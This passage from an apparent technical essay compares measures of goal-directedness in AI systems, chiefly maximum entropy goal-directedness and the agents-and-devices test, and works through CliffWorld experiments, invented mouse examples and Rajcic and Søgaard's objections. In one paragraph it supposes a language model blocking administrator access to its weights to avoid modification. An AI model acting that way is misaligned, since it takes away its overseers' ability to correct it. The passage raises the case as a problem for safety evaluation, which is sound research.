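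Ziebart and colleagues give a better argument for maximum entropy than a general preference for few assumptions. They prove that the maximum causal entropy policy minimises the worst-case surprise among all policies that fit the known facts. If an observer knows only that the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, predicting 0.8 on both sides guarantees an average surprise of 0.50, whatever the mouse does on each side. An observer who predicts that the mouse never misses cheese on the left does better if that is true, but has infinite surprise if the mouse sometimes misses there.

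The principle was meant for predicting imperfect behaviour, and Ziebart and colleagues tested it on a simulated helicopter. They generated five noisy, suboptimal attempts to hover and tried to recover the cost function behind them. An earlier method, which looked for a cost function that would make the demonstrated flying optimal, produced a poor controller because no optimal flight under any cost function had the features of the demonstrations. The maximum causal entropy model could treat the deviations as noise, and its controller did at least as well as the demonstrations. This is good evidence that the model works for imperfect agents, although the test used random noise. A person or an animal may make systematic mistakes, which maximum entropy policies don't represent.

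### Units, limits and influence

A utility function has no natural units. Getting the cheese is the same goal whether success and failure are worth +1 and −1 or 100 and 0, so the score should be the same in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues prove that replacing U with aU + b, for any nonzero a, leaves MEG unchanged. Policies with the same expected value of U also have the same expected value of aU + b, so both utilities sort the policies into the same groups, and the most random policy in each group is the same. Only β changes, to β/a.

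Since a can be negative, a system that systematically defeats a goal gets the same score as one that pursues it equally well, which is why the table is symmetrical. A mouse that never ends up with the cheese in a hundred trials must be keeping track of where the cheese is, and MEG measures how unlikely it is that the result is an accident. MacDermott and colleagues accept that one might prefer a negative score here, and note that one can multiply MEG by −1 whenever the policy does worse than random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different measure that is signed in this way. The unsigned version has some advantage for safety purposes, since a system that reliably works against what people want is at least as important to detect as one that works for it.

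The score can't be negative, because the observer can always set β = 0 and predict exactly as well as chance. This option is always available because no policy with the same expected utility is more random than the uniform policy, which makes the uniform policy one of the maximum entropy policies. The score also can't exceed the sum of ln |D| over all decisions, because a log probability can't exceed zero. One choice between two options allows at most 0.69, and ten choices between four options allow at most 13.9. Scores from problems of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a larger problem has more opportunities to provide evidence.

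A policy gets the maximum score if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. Suppose a mouse can go in four directions and finds cheese in two of them. A mouse that always picks the first of these two is optimal, but a prediction based on the goal gives each of them a probability of one half. Its score is ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69, half of the maximum. That seems right, because a mouse that moved at random would also find cheese half the time.

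Finally, a system scores zero for any utility it can't affect. Suppose a coin toss places cheese on the left or right, and a mouse sees the cheese and walks to it. The mouse goes right exactly when the cheese is on the right, so its moves correlate perfectly with the goal "the cheese should be on the right". But its moves don't affect where the cheese is, so every policy has the same expected utility. The predicted policy is the most random of these, the uniform one, which predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance, so the score is zero. A measure based on correlations alone would wrongly give this goal a high score, which is one reason to define the score in a causal model.

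Rajcic and Søgaard question this property. They imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, and doubt that the theorem covers this case, because one could draw the mouse's move as a cause of where it ends up. MacDermott and colleagues state the theorem only for graphs with no path from decision to utility, but their proof requires only that all policies have the same expected utility. That is also true of the black hole, so the score is still zero. Rajcic and Søgaard add that where zero is the only possible score, all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This would be a problem if a score of zero meant that the system has no such goal, but the mathematics only supports reading it as the behaviour being no evidence of such a goal.

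### A utility with fixed units

MEG is closely related to maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Ziebart and colleagues used for the helicopter. An observer records the averages of some features of the outcome, such as whether the mouse gets cheese and how far it walks. The method then finds the most random policy with the same averages. The solution has the exponential form given above, with a weighted sum of the features in place of β · U, and the observer reads the weights as the system's utility function.

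This method is used to find a utility, whereas MEG starts with one. As a shortcut, one could replace the weighted sum with the known utility and measure how well the resulting policy predicts the behaviour. Researchers often do something similar with utilities represented by a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that this works well in practice but that the original justification, based on matching averages, does not apply when the utility is not a weighted sum of features.

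The shortcut fails because it sets β to 1, which makes the predictions depend on the units of utility. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the model predicts that the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.88. If they are worth +2 and −2, the predicted probability is 0.98. The table shows the expected log probability for two mice.

| | Utility +1 or −1 | Utility +2 or −2 | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
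| Mouse that always goes to the cheese | −0.13 | −0.018 | −0.69 |
| Mouse that goes with probability 0.8 | −0.53 | −0.82 | −0.69 |

Doubling the numbers makes the perfect mouse look more goal-directed and makes the 0.8 mouse look worse than random, although the goal is the same. (MacDermott and colleagues give the first mouse's figures alongside the second mouse's MEG of 0.19, which is a little confusing.)

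MEG solves this problem by fitting β to the behaviour each time. For the 0.8 mouse, the best value is ln 2 with the first utility and half of that with the second, and both give the same policy. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also avoids this problem, because it fits the weights, including their size. In effect, MEG applies this older method with a single feature, the utility, whose weight is β.

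### When nobody knows the goal

When a system's goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues let the observer specify a class of utility functions, and define the class's score as the highest MEG of any function in it. The observer can instead specify only the *target variables* that the goal might concern, and the class is then every utility function of those variables.

If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the observer has just three goals to consider, apart from changes of units. The mouse can like cheese, dislike it or be indifferent. Liking and disliking give the same score, and indifference gives zero. With a third possible outcome, such as a few crumbs, the observer also has to consider how much the mouse values the crumbs compared with the whole piece.

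The target variables must include something the system affects, or the score is zero. Sometimes they must also include things it doesn't affect. For example, suppose a robot hears "red" or "blue", each half the time, and always fetches a block of that colour. If the colour of the block is the only target, the robot's score is zero, because it fetches as many red blocks as blue ones and no preference between colours predicts what it does. If the instruction is also a target, the class includes the utility "the block matches the instruction", and the robot gets the maximum score of 0.69. Similarly, for any system that takes its goal as an input, the targets need to include that input.

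MEG takes the highest score over a class of goals, whereas the agents-and-devices test takes a weighted average. Adding 96 irrelevant goals to a list of four lowered that test's probability of "agent" from 0.87 to 0.21. In MEG, adding goals never lowers the score, and irrelevant goals leave it unchanged. But MEG has no penalty for complicated goals, so a large enough class could contain a goal made up to fit the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues protect against this by letting the observer leave the system's own actions out of the target variables. Doing so rules out the goal "do exactly what I am doing", unless some target variable records the actions indirectly.

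### Intermediate goals that look final

People usually want money for what it buys, and a chess player takes a rook in order to win. Such intermediate goals can look like final ones. Let T be the final target and S a set of variables between the decision and T. S *screens off* the decision from T if, once an observer knows S, knowing the decision gives no further information about T. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in that case, the system's MEG for S is at least as high as its MEG for T.

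The proof converts any utility for T into one for S. Each value of S receives the expected utility of what follows from it:

U_S(s) = Σ_t P(T = t | S = s) · U_T(t)

Because S screens off the decision, these probabilities are the same for every policy. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under U_S as under U_T, so both utilities predict the same behaviour. Any prediction we can get from a goal about T we can also get from a goal about S, so the best prediction from S is at least as good as the best from T.

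The mouse on ice, for example, can't see the cheese, which is on the right nine times in ten, and always tries to go right. Its position screens off its choice from the cheese. The converted utility is 0.9 for being on the right and 0.1 for being on the left, and the mouse scores 0.69 for both position and cheese. MEG therefore can't distinguish whether this mouse wants cheese or just likes the right-hand square, but the adaptation test can.

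The inequality can also be strict. If a coin toss determines whether a mouse gets the cheese, but the mouse always goes to the warm right-hand square, its score is zero for cheese and 0.69 for position.

The theorem does not apply to a mouse that can see the cheese if position is the only intermediate variable. The cheese's location influences both the mouse's move and its success, so position alone doesn't screen off the move from success. This mouse goes left and right equally often, so its score for position is zero even if its score for cheese is at the maximum. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues explain that an agent may want an intermediate variable to take different values in different circumstances. Position and the cheese's location together do screen off the move from success, and the score for the pair is 0.69.

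An observer doesn't have to wait for a distant goal, because a system that is goal-directed towards the state of the world next week must be at least as goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow. This is guaranteed only if "the state of the world tomorrow" includes every route by which today's decision could affect next week.

### The algorithm for several decisions

The most random policy at each level of utility is harder to find when there are several decisions, because an early move affects which later moves are available. MacDermott and colleagues show that a Markov decision process has exactly one such policy for each attainable expected utility, and that a procedure called *soft value iteration* constructs it.

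Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor of five squares and can see the cheese at one end. It makes two moves, and its utility is 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise, so it has to move towards the cheese twice. Soft value iteration works backwards from the last move, computing a value Q for each action. After a first move towards the cheese, Q is 1 for continuing and 0 for turning back. After a first move away from it, Q is 0 for both actions, because the mouse can no longer reach the cheese.

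An ordinary planner would value each square by its best action, which gives 1 and 0. Soft value iteration uses a softened maximum:

V = (1/β) · ln Σ_d exp(β · Q(d))

With β = ln 9, or about 2.2, the square next to the cheese has a value of 1.05 and the square on the wrong side has a value of 0.32. These values are higher than the ordinary ones because they include a bonus for randomness. The mouse can't gain anything on the wrong side, but it loses nothing by moving at random there, so that square still gets the bonus. Ziebart and colleagues point out that replacing the softened maximum with an ordinary one turns the procedure back into the standard method for finding an optimal policy.

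These values serve as Q for the first move, and each action's probability is proportional to exp(βQ). The modelled mouse makes the first move correctly with probability 10/12 and the second with probability 9/10, so it gets the cheese 75% of the time.

The remaining task is to find the β that best predicts the observed mouse. Fortunately, the predictive score has a simple gradient:

d(score)/dβ = E_π[U] − E_πβ[U]

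The gradient is the observed mouse's expected utility minus the modelled mouse's, so β goes up when the observed mouse does better and down when it does worse. If the observed mouse gets the cheese 75% of the time, the gradient is 0.5 at β = 0, where the modelled mouse gets it 25% of the time, and 0.27 at β = 1, where the modelled mouse gets it 48% of the time. At β = ln 9 both mice succeed equally often and the search stops, with a MEG of 0.55 out of a possible 1.39. The score has only one peak as a function of β, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one. For a perfect mouse, β grows without limit, but the score still converges to 1.39.

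The gradient is this simple because of a cancellation that Gleave and Toyer work through for inverse reinforcement learning. The log probability of an action is β(Q − V), and Q already contains the expected V of the next step. When one adds up the steps, all the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

E_π[ Σ ln π_β ] = β · (E_π[U] − V_start)

The right-hand side depends on the observed policy only through its expected utility, so in a given Markov decision process and for a given goal, policies with the same expected utility get the same MEG. The mouse that never misses cheese on the left but often misses it on the right gets the same 0.19 as the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 on both sides. This makes MEG easy to compute but insensitive to any pattern in the mistakes.

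If the utility is unknown, a neural network can represent the candidate utility functions, and a second search adjusts the network's parameters at the same time as β. Its gradient also compares the observed system with the modelled one, so the search roughly raises the utility of states that the observed system visits more often and lowers the utility of states it visits less often.

This second search can stop at a local maximum. The utility function it finds still belongs to the class, so its MEG is a lower bound on the true score, which is the maximum over the class. In large environments, even the soft values have to be estimated from samples, so the bound is approximate. A high result is still good evidence that some goal predicts the behaviour, but a low result may only mean that the search missed a better utility function.

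The algorithm doesn't need a causal graph, but the observer must be able to run other policies in the environment to find out what the modelled mouse would achieve. Recorded behaviour can replace access to the observed policy, but not access to the environment. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions of the algorithm in a small grid world called CliffWorld.

### Random choice or a device as the rival

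MEG compares a goal with random choice, while the agents-and-devices test compares goals with a class of devices, which may follow rules of their own. The same behaviour can give very different results under the two comparisons.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese in all ten trials, with the cheese five times on each side. The goal predicts this perfectly if β is infinite, while random choice gives it a probability of 1/1,024. The odds are therefore 1,024 to 1, and their natural logarithm is the MEG of 0.69 multiplied by ten trials. In the test by Orseau and colleagues, the odds in favour of an agent were only 36 to 11, or just over 3 to 1. The device mixture learns the mouse's habit on each side after a few trials and soon predicts it almost as well as the goal does, whereas random choice keeps giving each side a probability of 1/2.

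A high MEG rules out luck but not a simple mechanism. The triangle that followed walls in the grid world was clearly a device by the Bayesian test. Its MEG for position, with every utility function over squares allowed, would still probably be well above zero, because a random walker wouldn't keep to the walls. The rock in the pipe is a starker case. If an observer grants it four options, only one of which blocks the flow, its MEG for reducing the flow is ln 4, the highest possible. "Stay put" predicts the rock's behaviour just as well as the goal does, but MEG doesn't include that comparison.

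MEG, however, has a clearer zero point than the Bayesian test. A random policy has a MEG of zero for every goal, whereas the Bayesian test favoured "device" for the triangle's random moves even though both of the test's mixtures predicted them worse than a uniform guess would.

The two methods also treat short records differently. MacDermott and colleagues say that averaging over recorded trajectories gives an unbiased estimate of MEG. This is true for any fixed modelled policy, but the observer chooses β after seeing the record. After a single trial, the best β is always plus or minus infinity, so a mouse that tosses a coin gets the maximum score of 0.69. After ten trials, the mouse still scores about 0.05 on average, and the error disappears only as the record grows. Orseau and colleagues average over ε instead of choosing the best value, and in their test a single choice between two actions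 leaves the probability of "agent" at exactly one half.

Xu and Rivera also use a random baseline, but they draw a whole policy at random, while MEG draws a new random action at every step. A randomly drawn policy can be perfectly consistent, for example by always turning left in the same square. Their ratio therefore compares a policy that is good for some reward with an arbitrary policy.

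## Experiments with the goal-directedness score and objections to it

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of their algorithm in CliffWorld, a grid with 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between them, so the agent has to go down, across and back up. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square up. Each step earns +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

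The known-utility score measures how well this reward function predicts a policy. For the unknown-utility score, a small neural network assigns a value to every square, and the algorithm searches for the values that best predict the policy. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the policies in these experiments instead of training a system to learn them, so they knew which reward each one was calculated for.

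### Easier goals and narrower ones

One experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal region. The region ran for one, two, three or four squares from the corner, along both the top row and the right-hand column, and the policy was always the best one for that region.

| Length of goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
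| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

If the agent has four possible moves, each step can add at most ln 4, or 1.39, to the score. A score of 37.8 therefore takes at least 28 steps. The goal is only nine columns away, so much of this score probably comes from the agent staying at the goal after it arrives.

MacDermott and colleagues explain the falling known-utility score by the number of policies that do well. When many policies reach the goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that anything was aiming for it. This makes sense, but the score drops from 37.8 to 16.8 and then rises to 18.9. The rise can't be random variation because the known-utility calculation is deterministic. Enlarging the region changes the agent's route and how soon it arrives, as well as the difficulty of the task. At four squares, the region fills the whole right-hand column.

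The unknown-utility score hardly changes, because under the best policy the agent heads for the nearest part of the region. A utility function that rewards only those nearest squares predicts this behaviour better than the real reward does. Fewer policies do well on the narrower goal, so doing well on it is stronger evidence of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues checked this by plotting how often the agent visits each square, and found that with a four-square region it consistently aims for the same part.

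The highest-scoring goal here is therefore not the one the policy was optimal for. An observer who knew only the unknown-utility result would correctly conclude that the agent is strongly goal-directed, but might wrongly expect it to stop pursuing its goal if someone removed the nearest goal squares.

In the first row of the table, the average unknown-utility score is 34.3, which seems too low. The score is the maximum over a class of utility functions, and a network of this size should be able to represent the real reward for 40 squares, at least very closely, so the maximum should be no lower than about 37.8. The search must have stopped at worse utility functions in at least some runs, which is possible because the algorithm guarantees only a lower bound. The shortfall can be detected here by comparison with the real reward, but that check isn't available when the goal is unknown.

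### Policies that make random mistakes

The other experiment started from a policy that always takes the best action and replaced a fraction ε of its actions with random ones.

| Share of random actions (ε) | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

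MacDermott and colleagues call the decline predictable, since a nearly random policy should not look goal-directed towards anything. (The known-utility score rises slightly at the end. One possible reason is that an agent that moves mostly at random but keeps drifting towards a corner beside a cliff could do a little worse than pure chance, and MEG counts that as evidence too.)

The size of the first drop is more surprising. The score falls from 37.8 for the perfect policy for the one-square goal to 2.4 for a policy that acts at random one time in ten. Expressed as odds against random choice over one episode, these scores are about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 1 and about 11 to 1.

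The agent's mistakes are hard to predict, but this explains only a small part of the drop in the known-utility score. With four options and ε = 0.1, the agent takes its best action 92.5% of the time. An observer who knew this would score 1.04 per step instead of 1.39, a loss of about 25%. The unknown-utility score falls by a similar proportion, from 34.3 to 26.1, while the known-utility score falls by 94%.

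A likely reason for the rest is that the agent makes minor and serious mistakes equally often, which a maximum entropy policy never does. Suppose a mouse makes two choices and gets each wrong 10% of the time. A mistake lowers its utility by 20 in the first choice and by 1 in the second. The most random policy with the same expected utility gets the first choice wrong 8% of the time and the second 47% of the time. That policy therefore predicts almost nothing about the second choice, and the mouse's score is 0.41, although an observer who knew its habits would score 0.74. In CliffWorld, a slip from the goal onto the cliff loses 20 points in a single step, while a detour through open squares loses very little. The neural network can partly avoid this problem by finding a utility function under which all slips lose about the same amount.

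A robot that tries to move toward the corner at every step but has a faulty motor could score a sixteenth as much as a robot with a working one. This is a reason to doubt that MEG measures how strongly a system pursues a goal.

### What the observer has to supply

MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, which is easy in CliffWorld. To score a content recommender, though, an observer would have to try other recommenders on the same users or build a convincing simulation of those users. MacDermott and colleagues list this need for access as a limitation.

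"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also acknowledges that MEG may take too much computation in larger settings. Its experiments ran on a laptop, but soft value iteration needs a value for every state, and an image of ten by ten black or white pixels already has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. Approximations exist, but the experiments so far don't show how well MEG works with them.

The score also depends heavily on the choice of target variables, which is a harder problem because more computing power wouldn't solve it. At one extreme, the observer can make the system's own actions the target. A mouse that always goes left scores zero when the target is cheese, but it gets the maximum of 0.69 when the target is the direction it moves in, because the utility "go left" predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum when its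 actions are the target, given a rich enough class of utility functions. They conclude that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative.

At the other extreme, if the observer leaves out the variable the system optimizes, the score is misleadingly low. The score also depends on how finely a variable records the outcome. Suppose a controller keeps a room within a degree of 20°C. If the target is only whether the pipes freeze, the controller scores low, because many policies that control temperature less precisely would also keep the pipes from freezing. If the target is the exact temperature, it scores much higher.

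MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend treating MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and they warn that a lack of evidence does not mean a lack of goals. This reading is sensible, but it makes MEG a one-sided safety test. A high score for a target that excludes the system's own actions is informative, at least about the conditions of the test, whereas a low score may mean only that the evaluator picked the wrong target.

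### Goals that a system cannot affect

Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach, beginning with cases where a system can't influence the outcome. In their first example, a mouse wanders at random through a grid that has no cheese in it. No strategy is better than any other for getting cheese, so random wandering is also optimal. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

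This would follow if MEG counted a system as goal-directed whenever its behaviour was optimal. But MEG requires the goal to predict the behaviour better than chance, so the score is zero for both the grid without cheese and Rajcic and Søgaard's black hole. They concede the first result in a footnote and describe such problems as technical and easy to address. The rock that fits the pipe is a better counterexample than either, because it can get the highest possible score.

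Their examples do raise a better objection, that a measure should distinguish between having a goal and being able to achieve it. A mouse in a locked cage next to some cheese scores zero however hungry it is. The robot with the faulty motor is a milder case. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, likewise warn that consistent failure may come from limited capability rather than the lack of a goal. MEG allows for incompetence by fitting the rationality parameter, but it then gives the less competent system a lower score. As a possible remedy, Rajcic and Søgaard mention measuring a system's capabilities separately and comparing its behaviour with the best those capabilities allow.

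### How finely to describe a goal

The objection about telling similar goals apart, such as wanting this piece of cheese and wanting any cheese, is harder to answer. Rajcic and Søgaard treat a goal as a state of the world described by a list of propositions. They ask how anyone could tell whether a system is pursuing that goal or one with an added proposition, such as winning a tennis match by a certain margin rather than just winning it. Replacing a proposition with a similar one raises a further problem. For instance, if the goal is to obtain cheese, it is unclear whether legally owning the cheese would satisfy it.

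MEG can sometimes distinguish between such goals. Suppose a mouse can go in four directions, with cheddar in one, brie in another and nothing in the other two.

| Mouse's policy | MEG for any cheese | MEG for cheddar |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheddar | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Goes to the cheddar or the brie with equal probability | 0.69 | 0.14 |

The second mouse clearly fits "any cheese" better. The first fits "cheddar" better, but it may like both cheeses equally and habitually turn right. As in CliffWorld, MEG is higher for the narrower goal when a system has several equally good ways to reach a broad goal and consistently uses one of them. If cheddar is the only cheese in the grid, "cheese" and "cheddar" get identical scores.

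The natural response is to change the grid, for example by taking away the cheddar to see whether the mouse goes to the brie. Several questions that Rajcic and Søgaard present as conceptual puzzles would also make good experiments, such as whether the mouse would chase a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, or would still go for cheese it could eat only later.

Arghal and colleagues cite a theoretical result that gives this response some support. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can design environments and watch the agent in each can in principle identify its goal. The result assumes that the agent observes everything, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to each new environment. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Without them, a mouse might ignore the brie either because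 it doesn't want it or because it didn't recognise it as food.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make the weaker assumption that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour. They use only this assumption to derive bounds on what the agent might do in an environment where nobody has observed it. These bounds set a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone. According to Arghal and colleagues, the limit arises partly because the agent's model of the world can differ from the real one.

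Experiments can separate any two goals that lead to different behaviour in some environment the experimenter can build, provided that the system understands the environment. No finite series of experiments can rule out every extra condition that someone might add to a goal, but the same limit applies to any generalisation from a finite number of observations. People don't treat that limit as a reason to deny that mice have food preferences.

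The objection weakens claims about which goal a system has more than it weakens claims that the system has some goal. Rajcic and Søgaard compare the mouse to a language model that might be trying to stop people from getting administrator access to its weights. Its goal could be to avoid modification or to keep the server secure against everyone. An evaluator would have good reason to worry in either case, but would need to know which goal the model has to predict what it would do when an authorised engineer logs in. A high score on the existing tests might fit both goals equally well.

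### Two mice in one grid

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the causal models behind MEG fail when there are several agents. In their example, two mice can smell the cheese at one end of a grid. They decide at the same time and each observes the other's decision, so each decision would influence the other. A causal network can't contain such a loop, because the product of one factor per variable would no longer give valid probabilities. There are methods for games, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that these need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. Reasoning about other minds adds to the difficulty. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

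The loop comes from how they set up the example. If both mice decide at the same moment, neither can react to the other's decision. If one reacts to what the other did a moment earlier, these are separate events and the arrow runs forward in time. Loops can arise between the mice's policies, since each may have adapted to the other, but an observer who knows how the second mouse behaves can treat it as part of the first mouse's environment. The first mouse then faces an ordinary decision problem, and the observer can calculate its MEG score without solving for both policies at once. It is hard for the second mouse to tell whether the first is bluffing, but the score depends only on what the first mouse does and what results from it.

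However, this approach assumes that the second mouse would behave in the same way whatever policy the first one had. MEG compares the observed policy with others the system might have followed, and an opponent who adapts would have changed the results of those other policies. The tax office example poses the same problem here as it did for the adaptation test. If the observer holds the taxpayers' behaviour fixed, the office scores zero for a goal it is pursuing quite effectively. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that a single-agent model can miss goals that work through other agents' reactions, although their example doesn't show it.

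### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. Several descriptions of the same system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They add that anyone who, like Dennett, treats intentions as a level of explanation has already given up on objective measurement.

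Dennett himself did not think so. He wrote in 1981 that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon". In a passage reproduced on *The intentional stance*, a university course page, he asks whether people's status as believers is merely "in the eye of the beholder", the phrase that Rajcic and Søgaard use as their title. He rejects the idea because the patterns in people's behaviour are real, which is also his reasoning in the stockbroker example.

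MEG fits this view fairly well. The score depends on the decisions, target variables and environment an observer chooses, but it is not a matter of opinion, because another observer who makes the same choices will calculate the same number. Similarly, a car's fuel consumption depends on the test route, but two laboratories that use the same route should agree on it.

The comparison is limited because people broadly agree on what counts as a typical journey but not on which target variables to use. An observer can't resolve this by choosing the targets that give the highest score, since that would select the system's own actions. How goal-directed a system is therefore has no answer until someone specifies the target variables and the environment. MacDermott and colleagues more or less accept this when they describe the choice of variables as a limitation. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument shows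 that the measure is relative, but that does not support their conclusion that it is not objective.

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite an experiment in which mice learned a general task structure and their brain activity tracked progress through the task. They take this to mean that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. This is a problem for researchers who look for goals inside a system, but MEG doesn't require the goal to be represented anywhere. They argue that it is a problem for behavioural measures too, because a step-by-step process may not produce the best overall route. MEG can handle suboptimal behaviour, although it handles systematic mistakes less well.

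In place of a score, they propose watching systems in realistic simulations with several agents, where researchers could study features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms without attributing mental states to anyone. They acknowledge that the results are only as good as the match between the simulation and the world, and that people's ways of using AI systems keep changing. Measuring persistence also raises the granularity problem again. Persistence means continuing towards the same outcome despite obstacles, so an observer still has to decide which outcome that is and how finely to describe it.

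Rajcic and Søgaard's practical disagreement is smaller than the title of their paper suggests. In a section on alternative views, they say they are open to using such measures as one tool among several, as long as researchers state their modelling assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings. For CliffWorld, researchers would then report 37.8 as the score of one policy for one reward function in one windy grid.

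## One frozen policy under the three definitions

MacDermott and colleagues scored only frozen policies in CliffWorld. In their formula, a policy is a set of probabilities, so a frozen policy can score as highly as one that is still learning.

Orseau and colleagues also think that a system that never updates can be a good candidate for an agent. They think AlphaGo's purely reactive policy network strongly invites the intentional stance, though this is an informal judgement because they never ran their test on the network. The test did classify the wall-following triangle, which is equally reactive, as a device, so following a fixed rule doesn't determine whether a system is an agent.

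Kenton and colleagues disagree. They write that a policy learnt by reinforcement learning, "in general, won't be an agent", because after training it won't adapt if its actions start to affect the world differently. The words "in general" allow exceptions, such as a policy that can still learn from its inputs.

The papers disagree about the same frozen policy, in addition to defining different terms ("agent" in one and "goal-directed" in another). Kenton and colleagues claim that only a system that would adapt can be said to be *trying* to influence something. On that view, a frozen policy isn't trying to achieve anything, even if it has a perfect MEG score.

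### A mouse that always steps towards the cheese

The following case is not from any of the papers. Its figures come from applying their published formulas to an invented mouse.

The mouse stands in the middle of three squares, sees cheese on the left or right, and follows a fixed rule of stepping towards it. An observer records ten trials, with the cheese five times on each side, and considers two equally likely goals, getting the cheese and avoiding it.

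When getting the cheese is the only goal considered, the agents-and-devices test gives a probability of 0.77 that this record came from an agent. The record's likelihood is 1/11 for an agent and 1/36 for a device that reacts to the cheese's side. Adding the goal of avoiding the cheese leaves the probability at 0.77, because the record's likelihood under that goal is also 1/11. The mouse's MEG for cheese is 0.69.

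The adaptation test has no result yet, because nobody has changed what the mouse's steps do.

### Reversing the effect of its steps

Now the experimenter rebuilds the floor so that a step to the left carries the mouse to the right, and vice versa. For the mouse on ice, this would reduce the chance of moving as intended from 1 to 0. The mouse with the frozen policy still steps towards the cheese, so it always misses.

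The device likelihood is still 1/36, since the mouse reacts the same way to the same sights. Every step is now a mistake for a mouse that wants the cheese and a best action for one that wants to avoid it. Each goal still has a likelihood of 1/11, so the probability of "agent" stays at 0.77. MEG stays at 0.69, with a rationality parameter of minus infinity instead of plus infinity.

Only the inferred goal changes. In MEG, this appears as a change in the sign of the rationality parameter. The Bayesian test as published can't detect it, because the two goals tie both before and after the reversal. If the observer instead assumes that an agent errs at most half the time, so that ε runs from 0 to 1/2, the total agent likelihood is still exactly 1/11, but the goals no longer tie. The mouse's behavior in the normal world gives odds of 2,047 to 1 that it wants the cheese, and its behavior in the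 reversed world alone gives the same odds that it wants to avoid the cheese.

A signed score would at least show that something had gone wrong. The measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* gives 1 for full goal-directedness and a negative number for doing worse than chance, so the mouse's score would fall from 1 to below zero. This assumes that the mouse is capable of stepping away from the cheese, which is debatable because its rule can't change.

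Perhaps the mouse wants the cheese and wrongly believes that its steps work as before. It would take exactly the same steps if it disliked cheese and understood the floor, so we can't tell from ten trials which combination of belief and goal it has.

Orseau and colleagues allow the modelled agent to have mistaken beliefs about its environment, which it corrects by Bayes' rule. If the modelled agent expects a normal floor and learns the truth from its first trial, the goal of getting the cheese predicts the first step and none of the other nine, while the goal of avoiding it predicts those nine but not the first. Both likelihoods fall to 1/110, and the probability of "agent" falls to 0.25. If the modelled agent never learns, the probability is 0.77 again. The observer therefore has to decide how quickly a real agent in the mouse's place would have noticed that the floor wasn't normal.

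The mouse's policy did not change when the effect of its steps changed, so there is no arrow from the mechanism of its position to its policy. The policy is frozen, so no other change would produce an arrow into it either, and the mouse is therefore not an agent by the adaptation test.

Behavioural measures can sometimes detect a reversal. The scores stay the same here because the mouse has only two options, so always missing the cheese is as specific as always reaching it. If the mouse can go in four directions, with cheese in one of them, there are three ways to miss, and reversing its steps reduces its MEG for cheese from 1.39 to 0.29. In the Bayesian test, twelve trials divided evenly among the four directions give odds of about 12,000 to 1 for "agent" in the normal world and 43 to 1 for "device" in the reversed one. An observer could restore the high scores by adding the goal "reach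 the square opposite the cheese", but would need some reason to take that goal seriously.

### Putting both worlds in one record

So far the observer has judged each world separately. Suppose instead that the record contains ten trials with normal steps and ten with reversed steps, again balanced between the two sides. A lamp is on whenever the steps are reversed. The frozen mouse ignores the lamp. A second mouse steps towards the cheese when the lamp is off and away from it when the lamp is on, so it gets the cheese every time.

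The frozen mouse gets the cheese in half of the trials, as often as it would by choosing at random, so its MEG for cheese falls to 0. The second mouse's MEG is still 0.69.

The result of the Bayesian test changes even more sharply. Each goal now correctly predicts only ten of the frozen mouse's 20 steps, which gives an agent likelihood of 1/(21 × 184,756), or about 1/3,900,000. A device that reacts only to the cheese's side has a likelihood of 1/121, so the odds are about 32,000 to 1 for "device". The modelled agents know about the reversal, so it is fairer to let the devices react to the lamp as well. The devices then have four contexts to learn instead of two, which lowers their likelihood to 1/1,296, but the odds are still about 3,000 to 1 for "device". For the second mouse, the agent likelihood is 1/21, so the odds are 62 to 1 for "agent".

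| Record | Agents-and-devices test | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen mouse, normal steps | 3.3 to 1 for agent | 0.69 |
| Frozen mouse, reversed steps | 3.3 to 1 for agent | 0.69 |
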